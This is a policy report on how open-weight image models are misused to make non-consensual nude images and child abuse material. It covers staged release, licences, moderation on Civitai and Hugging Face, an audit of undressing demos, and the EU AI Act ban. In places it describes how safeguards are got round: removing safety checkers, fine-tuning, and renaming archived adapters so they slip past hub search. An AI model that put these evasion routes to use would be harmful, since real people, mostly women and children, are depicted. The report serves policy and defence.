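OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. Irene Solaiman, who worked on that release, later described the range of release options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), from a fully closed model, through services that let people use a model without downloading it, to downloadable weights and full openness. Her paper helped move the debate beyond a choice between open and closed.

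Casper et al. and Kamachee et al. recommend increasing access gradually. Alder could first offer the model as a service on its own computers and see how often people ask it to undress someone, and which requests get past its filters. It could then offer a fine-tuning service, where customers supply pictures and Alder trains and runs the modified model. This would show what people want to teach the model while Alder could still change the model. Alder would release the weights last, after adding any further safeguards.

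Casper and colleagues note that a developer using a fine-tuning service as a trial would typically not restrict what customers train on, because it wants to observe realistic misuse. With intimate images, an unrestricted trial would harm real people, because Alder would be making fake nudes on its own computers and giving them to customers. Alder could instead record the attempts and refuse to generate the pictures, but it would learn less about what a modified model can do.

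In a staged release, people who plan to abuse the model can wait for the weights. Staging is best at revealing misuse that the developer didn't expect, and developers now expect fake nudes. For that kind of misuse, staging is more useful for finding out which safeguards fail, provided the developer is willing to delay or cancel the final stage. Black Forest Labs (2025) presented the hosted and open-weight versions of FLUX.2 in the same launch post, so it had little chance to learn from public use of the hosted service before the first weights came out.

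A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server. This is awkward for diffusion models because the user's computer would have to contact the server at every denoising step, and the sample code on Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev* page uses 50 steps for one picture. Casper and colleagues write that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and that nobody knows how well the approach would protect large ones.

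### Reports of harm and withdrawal

After release, a developer depends largely on other people to report abuse. Black Forest Labs has an email address for feedback and says it watches for misuse among developers who use its open models. Stability AI accepts reports from anyone, but received none about models producing CSAM in the year its own report covers. The lack of reports is little evidence that abuse didn't happen, since the person in a fake nude rarely knows which model made it.

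Thorn wants hotlines and companies to record whether an image is AI-generated and, if they know, which model and prompt produced it. If investigators shared the model names with releasers, Alder could learn that its model was causing harm without seeing any user's private pictures. Researchers can report problems too. Before publishing their results, Friedrich and colleagues told developers how often the developers' models produced unsafe images, so that the developers could respond. Once weights are public, a developer's main response is to fix the next version.

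The developer can also withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues list withdrawing and replacing hazardous models as one measure. They say withdrawal can make a model much less accessible, even though existing copies still work. Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a case study by Thorn, also recommends that developers and hosts remove some models. Its main example is Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway took down nearly two years after its release, when people had built thousands of fine-tunes on it.

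Withdrawing a model would probably be more effective in the first days after release, before people have made many copies, adapters and tutorials. It would also make the model harder to get for legitimate users, including researchers who need it to repeat earlier experiments on safeguards.

### What the Thorn signatories have reported

In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit focused on responsible technology, persuaded leading AI companies to sign the best-known voluntary commitments on AI-generated child abuse images. The signatories promise to consider child safety when they develop, release and maintain their models. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* lists more specific promises, such as removing child sexual abuse material from training data and keeping pictures of children separate from adult sexual content.

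*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), the first annual report to cover all the signatories, lists eleven companies, including Stability AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Civitai but not Black Forest Labs or Alibaba. Mistral AI, a French signatory, said it did not offer its own image generator and relied on Black Forest Labs for image generation. A company can therefore sign the commitments while its customers use an image model from a company that has not signed.

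Companies could answer a survey or refer Thorn to reports they had already published. Stability AI referred Thorn to its reports. Thorn did not audit the answers or the reports. For companies that agreed, it compared their answers with their promises and listed what was missing. Civitai had no gap on training data, but only because it hosts other people's models and does not train its own.

Google reported that it found some CSAM while preparing training data in 2025 and passed it to the US authorities' clearing house for such reports. Stability AI found none, but Google's result isn't necessarily worse, because a company that searches harder may find more. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, reported that its detector for sexual content was about 95% accurate but that its age-estimation tools were less accurate. Weaker age estimates make it harder to separate pictures of children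 from sexual content.

Thorn reports that companies across the group blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and removed hundreds of models built to create abuse images. The figure for blocked attempts covers services that companies run, not downloaded models. Thorn found that almost no open releases mark their output as AI-generated, and Stability AI confirms that its own do not. Thorn wants developers to give open-weight models the same data cleaning, misuse testing and reporting channels as closed ones, and to look for safeguards that still work after a model is modified.

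These commitments concern children, so a company could keep all of them and still release a model that makes fake nudes of adults such as Maya. Some of the measures would protect her too, especially removing adult sexual images from training data. But a company can also keep its promise to separate those images from pictures of children by removing the pictures of children instead.

More formal standards are being developed. In March 2024, IEEE, an engineering standards body, approved a project to write a recommended practice on child safety for open and closed generative models. The working group voted in September 2025 to put its draft to a ballot. In December, Thorn (2025) announced a safety protocol, written with the AI Security Institute, for developers and for companies that host models. Thorn hopes such standards will let outside auditors check what companies now report about themselves.

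### Licences that forbid misuse

Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion models under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which lets people use, modify and sell the model but forbids certain uses, including breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors, harassing or defaming people, and spreading personal information that could be used to harm someone. The licence doesn't mention intimate images, though its ban on harassment would cover what Daniel did to Maya. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version has to pass on the same restrictions.

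The licence also reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse remotely and to update the model, but the licensor has no technical means of doing either with ordinary downloaded weights.

The releaser is the obvious party to enforce such a licence because it granted the permission. Maya, who did not agree to the licence, would usually need to rely on other law. To act against the nudify app, Alder would have to identify the operator, prove that the app runs its model, and sue in a country whose courts the operator can't ignore. The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights, which could weaken a claim against someone who never agreed to the terms. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can indicate whether one model descends from another, but methods for tracing ancestry still work less well on models merged from several parents.

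No publicly reported court case appears to have enforced OpenRAIL-M against someone making intimate images. Black Forest Labs calls its licences enforceable and says it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models, but it does not report how many it has sent or what resulted. Kamachee and colleagues consider such terms effectively unenforceable. They are right about anonymous people using a model at home, but a company with a registered address, a hosting contract and a bank account has more to lose.

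Black Forest Labs released three of the FLUX.2 models under a non-commercial licence. That restriction may be more useful against nudify apps than a ban on sexual images, because an operator who charges customers without permission breaks the licence whatever the pictures show. The company would still have to prove that the app uses FLUX.2. It released the two smallest models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not restrict what people use a model for. Alibaba uses the same licence for Wan and its image model Qwen-Image. Apache 2.0 offers the least protection, yet it covers the lightweight models that Black Forest Labs expects people to run most often on their own computers, where the company has the least oversight.

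Licence terms alone show little sign of reducing misuse. Stable Video Diffusion's licence prohibits NCII in two sections, which are among the most detailed terms in the review, yet the model came up more often than any other in the sexual Reddit forums that Kamachee and colleagues searched. A licence does give hubs and payment companies a stated rule to cite when they cut off an operator.

### The burden on small labs

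Testing, staged release and years of monitoring are easier for a large company than for a university group or a few volunteers. A lab that has never run an online service would have to build one, moderate it and pay for the computing, even for an experimental model that few people may use. If every releaser had to do this, only large firms might be able to publish weights, which would undermine one of the main reasons for openness.

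But releasers' size does not explain most of the gaps in reporting found by the review of video models. Alibaba, Tencent and Nvidia could easily afford to do more than they reported. Black Forest Labs, which calls itself a small team, paid for outside testing of five models. Its example shows that a releaser doesn't need Alibaba's resources to do this, but not that a student project could, because Black Forest Labs is a successful company.

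Some duties take little work. A lab can state in a page or two which images it removed, what threshold it used and what it did not test. Basic testing is also manageable, since judging 3,800 pictures at a minute each would take about 63 hours. But a small lab may have neither the legal permission nor the trained staff for tests involving images of children. A public testing centre could run those tests, and the fine-tuning tests, for labs that can't.

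The more expensive duties could depend on what a model can do and how many people are likely to use it. Releasers would have little to test in a generator of factory-defect images but much more to do for a photo editor that preserves faces. Exempting all academics would be a mistake, since a university group worked on the first Stable Diffusion, and its later misuse did not depend on who had trained it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers who choose open release must accept responsibility for safeguards as part of openness. It also warns that developers may not use the more demanding protections without better incentives, clearer norms and outside support.

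## What do model hubs allow, and what happens when they remove models?

After Alder publishes its weights, the model hub is the next company that can act. It can refuse, hide or delete the hobbyist's fine-tune. The two most important hubs for image models are Civitai, which specializes in them, and Hugging Face, which hosts models of every kind and had more than 2.9 million by July 2026. Both prohibit sexual images of real people without their consent, but have enforced this rule poorly, partly because models are hard to moderate and partly because of choices the companies made.

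### Why a model is harder to judge than a picture

A moderator can recognize a picture of a naked woman by looking at it, but has to run a model with the right prompt to learn what it can draw. Gorwa and Veale add that a model can contain content as well as create it, because some models memorize training pictures and can reproduce them. The hub usually can't see the training data, so it may not discover a problem until many people are using the model.

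They describe three ways to judge a model: by its maker's intent, by misuse that has already happened, or by what people are likely to do with it. Each would work badly on the hobbyist's fine-tune. The hobbyist can hide the intent behind a bland title. To show misuse, someone would have to trace a fake nude back to the file, which is rarely possible. A rule about likely use would catch the fine-tune, but it might also catch Alder's base model and many others that people mostly use harmlessly.

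Users can also combine two permitted models to make a forbidden picture. Gorwa and Veale point out that Civitai made this easy despite its own rules.

Hugging Face had no policy on harmful models when it faced its first well-known case in 2022. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned a language model on posts from a hateful section of 4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings and no one-click demo. The staff eventually blocked it because they could find no licence or access rule that would limit it to research. In August 2022, the company published clear rules for comments but only asked for public feedback on how to treat models. It published its first list of restrictions covering both in June 2023.

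It is still unclear whether Hugging Face's list of restricted content covers likeness adapters. A version from August 2023 restricted content published without the consent of the people it represents, which could cover any adapter of a real person. Yet 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, from July 2025, found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade such models. Hugging Face's decisions have not settled the question. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder removed one Xi model partly on the ground that the company's terms forbid impersonation without consent, while very similar models of Joe Biden stayed online.

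### Civitai's early rules on real people

Justin Maier launched Civitai in late 2022 with almost no moderation. When users asked about its legal position, staff replied that they had copied their terms from a standard hosting agreement and that "none of us are lawyers". In mid-2023 the site published detailed rules, which allowed pictures of real people only in clothing that would satisfy a "conservative high school dress code". It still distributed adapters that reproduced real people's likenesses, which could be used to make the sexual pictures it prohibited.

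Civitai scanned uploaded pictures with Amazon's image-recognition software. If a model was marked as depicting a real person, a moderator had to approve new pictures made with it before they appeared on the site. But according to Gorwa and Veale, this review seemed to depend on the uploader choosing to add the mark, and anyone planning to break the rules had a reason not to. In November 2023 Civitai extended its rules to every picture that users generated on its servers, even if they never posted it. One user responded by spending an hour downloading models of celebrities to use at home.

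The company was growing quickly at the time, and in 2023 it raised $5 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Gorwa and Veale think the search for investors may have encouraged the new rules. But the company also introduced "bounties", rewards that users could offer for a model of something they wanted, including a particular real person. In December 2023 OctoML, one of its cloud-computing suppliers, stopped working with it over concerns that users were generating CSAM.

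Maier defended light moderation to Goldman that month in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*. He said that people making sexual content had improved the models for everyone, and compared removing them to pulling up weeds and losing the wheat too. He called the abusers a small portion of users. Civitai said that less than 20% of posted content was rated PG-13 or above. That figure is hard to reconcile with the much higher shares Wagner and Cetinic found, although the company may have counted differently.

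Civitai had 15 employees, and its users generated about 3 million images a day, too many for the staff to check by hand. The company could still have stopped hosting likeness adapters or offering bounties for them, which would have required far fewer decisions. Instead, in April 2024 it added a private storage service that let users keep access to a model after Civitai deleted it from the public site.

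### Payment companies and the May 2025 ban

Gorwa and Veale suggested in 2024 that governments and campaigners could put pressure on an uncooperative hub through the companies it depends on, such as payment processors. The next year, payment processors pressed Civitai to change its content rules, and in May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all models of identifiable real people. Civitai had kept hosting these models through nearly two years of critical press coverage, so the threat to its income was probably decisive.

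Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, according to data that Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media. This is more than Hawkins and colleagues counted through the end of 2024, perhaps because the figure includes newer uploads and models without a celebrity tag.

Payment companies can force a change quickly, but they act to protect their own business. 404 Media reports that they did not want to be associated with non-consensual pornography. They had little reason to ask for exceptions, and the deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin that someone might have wanted for satire. Their influence depends on how much a hub needs customers' card payments.

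Civitai was still operating in July 2026. The ban covered likenesses but not sexual content, and Kamachee and colleagues found many sexual models there in October 2025. Someone who wants to combine one of these models with a likeness adapter now has to get the adapter elsewhere.

### What happened to the deleted models

Many of the adapters went to Hugging Face. Civitai users began organizing an archive on the chat service Discord in early May, when the company first indicated that it would change its rules. They worked faster after the formal announcement, which gave uploaders a short period before the deletions. Some archivists shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches.

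In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. The archivists had given them generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. People found them through a separate website, which matched each model's old name, address or file hash to its new location. The 404 Media reporter used that website and Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models.

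A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still online. Transformer's journalists also found one designed to make sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. That model had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, so the site was evidently hosting such models before Civitai announced the ban and the archivists began uploading theirs.

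Transformer sent Hugging Face the links, and the company removed only some of the models. One that stayed up made videos of the same actress, and its description referred to a film released when she was 15. A few accounts had uploaded much of the material, and Hugging Face did not ban them. Its head of communications asked people to report violations but did not say whether the company looked for them itself.

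Eleven months after that, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (2026) found similar adapters still available. They depicted members of Congress, a senior judge and several women who had become famous as teenagers. One user had posted more than a dozen for making nude images of political figures. Hugging Face had removed the model of the teenage-looking actress and some or all of the content from the accounts in the earlier investigation, but most of those accounts still existed. These findings show that the company left some clear violations online for months after journalists had publicized the problem. Because the journalists were looking for violations, their findings don't measure what proportion of Hugging Face's models break its rules.

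### What the ban achieved

The 5,000 re-uploaded models were about a tenth of those Civitai deleted. The true share was probably higher, since the archivists were still working and 404 Media could find only what their website listed. Even a complete archive would have been less convenient than Civitai. The files on Hugging Face had names like "Test model", while Civitai displayed sample pictures, ratings and comments beside each model and could generate images on its own servers.

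People who already knew about the archive lost little. Cui and colleagues still saw signs of celebrity adapters in use on 4chan in early 2026, and the deepfake websites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied became busier in the spring of the ban. Neither study was designed to test Civitai's decision, but their results give no sign that it greatly reduced abuse.

The ban may have done more to discourage new adapters than to remove old ones. Archives can preserve existing adapters, such as those of film stars, but anyone who makes a new one, of a local newsreader for example, can no longer share it on the largest public site. The benefit of discouraging new adapters will shrink as people turn to image editors that need only one photo.

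Civitai's advance notice also helped the archivists. Hubs have a fair reason to give notice, because uploaders may have no other copy of lawful work. But a hub could block public downloads on the day of the announcement and let uploaders retrieve only their own files. That would prevent a last-minute rush to download, though it would not remove copies people had already saved.

### An audit of Hugging Face's demos

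Hugging Face also runs models for people who never download anything. Its "Spaces" are small web applications, mostly free demos, that users build and the company hosts. A visitor to an image-editing Space can upload a photo, type an instruction and receive the edited picture. In *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined the demos in three ways:

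| Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do Spaces filter requests or pictures? | A language model read the code of popular Spaces that output images or video | 3% checked their output; none checked requests or uploaded photos |
| Can the underlying models undress someone? | Researchers gave nine models one plain request and an AI-generated photo of a clothed woman | Seven complied |
| What do visitors ask for? | Researchers opened their own image-editing Spaces and logged requests for a week | 73% of 1,081 requests were sexual |

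About 15 of the nearly 500 Spaces in the code review had an output filter, and most of those relied on the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion. But the language model checked only for moderation in a Space's own code, so it could have missed a filter run by an outside service or a safeguard trained into the weights.

The second test partly fills this gap, because a model with an effective safeguard in its weights would not have complied. The nine models were behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest on 25 June 2026. The researchers did not disguise the request. According to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. The result applies to leading image editors, not to Hugging Face as a whole. Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating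 adult deepfakes*, describes the finding as covering most of the site's models, but a test of nine models out of 2.9 million can't support that claim.

For the third test, the researchers did not advertise their Spaces as sexual, and every visitor got an error message instead of a picture. Of the roughly 790 sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 requests, or 6.7% of the sexual ones, concerned a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognizable public figure.

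The 73% is a rough estimate for a few Spaces in one week, though even a much lower figure would be alarming. Bouchaud and Semenzin call it a lower bound, because a Space marketed for sexual content would attract more such requests, but their data don't justify that confidence. They removed identical requests, but someone who got the error message might have reworded the request and tried again, and each new wording would count. To protect privacy, they recorded no accounts or devices, so they can't say how many people were involved. A second language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked only a subset by hand. They also acknowledge that some of the uploaded faces may have been AI-generated.

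### Hugging Face's response and the regulators

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools use safeguards and said it was working on it. It also said it was not technically able to filter requests or scan pictures across the whole platform. Both statements appear in a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan to Delangue, which cites reporting by WIRED and was published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried such filtering, how many tools it had removed and how a victim could report one, and requested answers by 20 August.

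*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. A referral is a request for the authorities to look into a matter and does not establish that the company broke any law.

Hugging Face could require a working filter in any Space that edits photos of people, as a condition of using its computers. The company may be right that no single filter would work across 1.5 million Spaces, because each runs its own code and handles pictures differently, but it doesn't need to filter translation tools or speech recognizers. Some Space authors have already added a filter. Visitors to someone else's Space can't leave the filter out, as they could if they downloaded the model and ran it themselves.

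The audit's follow-up also weakens the claim of impossibility. On 5 August, the project page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can make NCII. Hugging Face could run such a test regularly and send the results to a moderator, even if it made some mistakes.

Hugging Face bears more responsibility for these demos than for the files it hosts. It supplies the file when Daniel downloads a model and runs it at home, but if he uses a Space that runs on the company's hardware, its computers also generate the picture of Maya. That makes its role much closer to that of a nudify app's operator. The company may not know about his request, but it could arrange for a filter to block it.

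Hugging Face is no longer a tiny start-up. Transformer reports that its annual revenue rate passed $100 million in June 2026. In September the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion and said the hub would remain an open platform (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027 (The Energy Mag, 2026, *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*). Nvidia also releases open models, including the video family Cosmos, so the same company would both release models and own a leading hub.

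### What model creators think of the rules

Most proposals for moderating hubs would add work for the people who upload models. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who make image models for personal reasons. The interviewees generally supported rules against explicit harm but said they had no clear way to verify that a model was safe. They had built their models on other people's, often without knowing much about the original training, and were unsure how much responsibility they bore. They relied on their own judgment and users' comments.

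They also used some of the hubs' tools for purposes other than safety. For example, features for crediting a model's sources helped them build a reputation. Their sense of responsibility came more from the communities where they shared work than from formal policies. Of the 19, twelve shared models in private Discord groups. Six of those twelve listed their models nowhere else, so a hub's rules would not directly affect them.

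The participants described projects such as hairstyles, anime characters and educational pictures. People who make adapters for abuse would be less likely to volunteer for such an interview, so the study is better evidence about the creators a hub might burden than about those it needs to stop. A simple test they could run before uploading would be more useful to creators like the participants than more written principles.

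### Weighing the options

A hub could test each image model when someone uploads it. To check for a likeness adapter, it could generate several ordinary portraits, with no sexual images, and see whether the same face keeps appearing. The test can't determine whether the person exists or has consented, so the hub would have to ask the uploader for proof or reject all realistic likenesses, as Civitai now does. For a photo-editing model, the hub could repeat the audit's test with a synthetic picture of an adult.

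Computing power would not be a serious obstacle to testing models. If a test took one minute on one graphics processor, testing all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face would take about 48,000 hours, or 20 days on a hundred processors. Most of those models don't make images, so the actual workload would be smaller. Handling mistakes would be harder. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, testing 100,000 harmless models would wrongly flag 1,000, and someone would have to review the appeals. Gorwa and Veale found that Civitai's forums were already full of complaints about decisions that users believed were automated.

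Limits on search take less work, but they help only when people find a model by searching. Bouchaud and Semenzin found undressing demos with a simple search, and such limits could hide these from casual visitors. They wouldn't stop people from reaching an adapter called "Test model" through a link on another website. A login requirement is also weak, because hubs don't verify the contact details people give. Gorwa and Veale suggest that some such barriers may amount to "friction theatre".

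Hubs could also share a list of banned files. Civitai already calculates a hash for every model, and Wagner and Cetinic's list included the hashes of the deleted ones. Hugging Face could have compared new uploads with that list in the summer of 2025 at very little cost. An ordinary hash catches only exact copies, since any change to the file produces a different one. A better system would compare what an adapter does to the base model. Recall that a LoRA adapter adds the product BA to the weights. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes the file but not the product:

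(2B)(½A) = BA

A hub that compared the products would recognize the two files as the same adapter. It could also set a threshold to catch near matches, though some of those matches would be false. Before relying on a shared list, hubs would need to agree on who may add a file and how an uploader can challenge the decision. The removal of the Xi Jinping models shows the need for such rules, because the co-founder also objected to models made for "political purposes". A list of adapters that make sexual images of real people would be easier to defend than one that covers every likeness.

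Banning repeat uploaders requires the least new technology, and it could be very effective where a few accounts post much of the material. Civitai had a three-strikes policy by late 2023, but Gorwa and Veale thought the site seemed reluctant to remove offending users. A banned person can open a new account, but a hub can restrict bulk uploads from new accounts and check their first files against the shared list.

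Hugging Face should start by filtering the demos. It controls the computers that run them, their visitors are often people who could not or would not install a model, and filtering them wouldn't affect researchers who download the weights. Next, it should match uploads against known files and close the accounts that keep uploading them, because both steps require few difficult judgments. Testing every new model would cover unreported adapters but burden ordinary creators the most, so a hub could begin with models that produce realistic likenesses or edit photos.

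## What does the European Union's ban require of releasers, modifiers and hosts?

Model hubs have mostly set their own rules for undressing tools, but on 2 December 2026 the European Union (EU) began to apply a ban on AI systems that generate CSAM or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer such systems in the EU. It clearly covers the operator of the nudify app that Daniel used. Whether it covers Alder is uncertain, because the ban applies to AI "systems", and the weights Alder published may legally be only a "model".

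### How the ban got into a simplification law

The EU added the ban through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a law of 8 July 2026 intended mainly to make the AI Act simpler to apply. The Spanish government and members of the European Parliament had pushed for the ban early in the year, when images of people undressed by Grok were in the news.

The governments' early doubts were largely about timing. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Finland objected that new prohibitions would delay a law that companies needed before August. Belgium supported Spain's aim but did not want it to delay the rest of the law. Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law, and Ireland wanted careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

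In April, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies the social effects of automated systems, recommended that open-source providers not be liable when other people misuse or jailbreak their systems, as long as the providers take appropriate precautions and the systems don't explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes. The Council of the EU (2026) put the ban on the agenda for talks with Parliament on 28 April. The two sides reached a deal in May, and Parliament approved it in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

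### Which images the ban covers

The prohibition has two clauses, both printed in full in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act. Article 5(1)(ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. The material is lawful under this clause if the person gave explicit consent specific to that use, so Maya's agreement to pose for a holiday photo would not count.

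Article 5(1)(bb) covers CSAM as EU criminal law defines it. The clause doesn't require an identifiable child, so wholly synthetic material can fall under it. The only exception is for people with a legal right under national law to make the material, such as police investigators.

The amending law's recitals, the explanatory notes before its binding articles, describe the limits of the clause on intimate images. Intimate parts include genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban does not cover a realistic picture of someone in a bikini if it shows none of these parts and no explicit activity. Many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok would therefore remain lawful under this clause, as would apps that can only put a person in swimwear. The clause also excludes cartoonish pictures of real people. Article 5(1b) excludes edits that change the background or brightness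 of an existing nude photo without exposing more of the body.

### When a provider breaks the ban

A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. It can be a provider even if it charges nothing. Article 5(1a) prohibits a provider from doing this with a system that meets either of two tests:

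- **Purpose:** the system is intended to generate the prohibited material.
- **Foreseeability:** the system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The Act determines a system's purpose from what its provider writes in instructions, advertisements and technical documents. A nudify operator could try to avoid the purpose test by advertising its system as an ordinary photo editor, as some already do. The foreseeability test closes much of that loophole, because it depends partly on what the system can do.

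Under the foreseeability test, a general image generator is lawful if it has adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report. Recital 12 gives cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and pictures, restricting use and detecting abuse as examples of possible measures. Adequate measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The recital gives no failure rate, so a provider whose model fails on 1 request in 1,000 can't tell from the text whether that is low enough.

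For open models, the most important phrase is "significant technical modification", which the article does not define. Deleting a safety checker takes a small change to the software around the model, and loading somebody else's adapter may take a click. If neither counts as significant, a releaser would have to answer for what its model does without the checker and with popular adapters, and few capable open models would pass. If both count, the releaser need only secure the model as published. The wording best fits a middle reading, in which retraining a model on explicit pictures is a significant modification but leaving out a filter that comes in a separate folder is not. Alder could then not rely on a safety checker alone, but it would not have to make its weights withstand determined fine-tuning, which no existing method can do.

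Recital 12 limits the duty to correct misuse to measures that are reasonable for the system in question, taking into account how the provider distributes it, for example as an open-source release. Alder would therefore probably not have to repair copies that people have already downloaded.

The provider of a system intended for consensual intimate images of real people must also distribute it in a way that makes it possible to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A website could require this consent before it generates anything, but someone who posts an undressing adapter for anonymous download has no practical way to do so. Henrik Alexandersson, who writes for a Swedish digital-rights group, objects that such tools can hardly determine whether consent exists (Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*). Checking consent is difficult for general-purpose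 editors, but a provider that cannot do it can still block the generation of nude images of people in uploaded photos.

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so Alder could fine-tune a private copy of its own model to see how easily the safeguards fail. For CSAM, the recitals mention red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) as a legitimate activity where national law provides a defence. A developer would still need that defence, because the AI Act doesn't override criminal law.

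### Why the ban does not reach Daniel

A deployer, the Act's term for a person or organisation that uses a system, breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of generating the prohibited material. An advertising agency breaks it by deliberately getting around a good safeguard to generate such material, but not by accidentally getting a nude picture from a badly protected generator, even if the generator's provider has broken the ban.

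The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Alexandersson writes that the ban also applies to private individuals, including people who run a model at home, but this doesn't fit the definition. Daniel made the picture of Maya for personal reasons, so Article 5 doesn't cover him, and he could be held liable only under other laws, such as national criminal law. Someone who takes payment to make fake nudes for others would have a much weaker claim to be acting privately.

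The AI Act therefore regulates the supply of these tools and their professional use. Most people who download an open model to abuse it are private users, so the meaning of "AI system" is particularly important.

### Are published weights a system or a model?

Article 5 of the Act prohibits only AI systems, and the Act's text strongly suggests that weights alone are not a system. The Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions. A file of weights does nothing until software runs it. The Act also separates models from systems, describing a general-purpose AI model as something that developers can integrate into various systems, and a downstream provider as one whose system integrates a model. Recital 97 of the original 2024 Act explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to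 become a system.

The best evidence that the ban covers bare weights is in the amending law. It mentions open-source releases in discussing a provider's duties, and two of its suggested safeguards, data cleaning and refusal training, shape the weights themselves. Lawmakers evidently expected the ban to affect some people who release open models. But this doesn't prove that they meant to include bare weights, because an open-source release can be a complete program with an interface, and a company that both trains a model and builds an app from it could also use those two safeguards.

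The likely positions of five actors follow from this distinction:

| Actor | Likely position under the ban | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that publishes only weights | Outside the ban, as the provider of a model | Whether weights packaged with code to run them are a system |
| Firm that publishes weights with a runnable demo | Provider of the demo, which needs adequate safeguards | Whether a filter on the demo is enough when the download has none |
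| Modifier who posts an adapter | Provider if the adapter is part of a complete system | Whether the adapter alone counts, and whether a hobby is a commercial activity |
| Hub that hosts files | Usually not a provider, but must act on illegal files it knows about | Which files are illegal |
| Hub that runs demos | The author of each demo is the likelier provider | Whether the hub shares responsibility for what its computers generate |

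Few firms publish weights alone. Stable Diffusion's download page has folders for the text encoder, the safety checker and other parts, and a short program can run them together. If a court treated such a package as a system, Alder would have to meet the foreseeability test. If it did not, the ban would awkwardly cover a more careful company that packaged its model with a filter and an interface, while Alder could stay outside it by publishing only the weights.

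The law is clearer about demos. If Alder puts an image editor on its website and invites the public to try it, Alder is providing a system, and a plain request to undress someone is foreseeable misuse. But Alder might satisfy the law by filtering the demo and leaving the downloadable weights without safeguards, in which case the ban would not protect people from anyone who downloads the model.

It's also unclear how the ban applies to older releases. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 has been available since 2022. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, Köver (2026) writes for the German news site netzpolitik.org that companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems, which implies that existing services must comply. That requirement makes sense for a service that its owner can update,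 but it's harder to apply to an archived file that someone other than the original releaser has re-uploaded.

### What the open-source exemption leaves out

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, but not if they fall under Article 5. Supplying a nudify program on the EU market is therefore illegal even if its author publishes all its code under Apache 2.0. The exemption reduces the burden on useful open software, and lawmakers saw no reason to extend it to practices they had prohibited.

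An open-source provider must still determine whether its system falls under Article 5, using the same purpose and foreseeability tests as everyone else. A general image editor with adequate safeguards falls outside the ban, but it may still lose the open-source exemption, which excludes systems covered by Article 50, on transparency, as well as those covered by Article 5. Article 50 requires providers of image generators to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on the day the ban began (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

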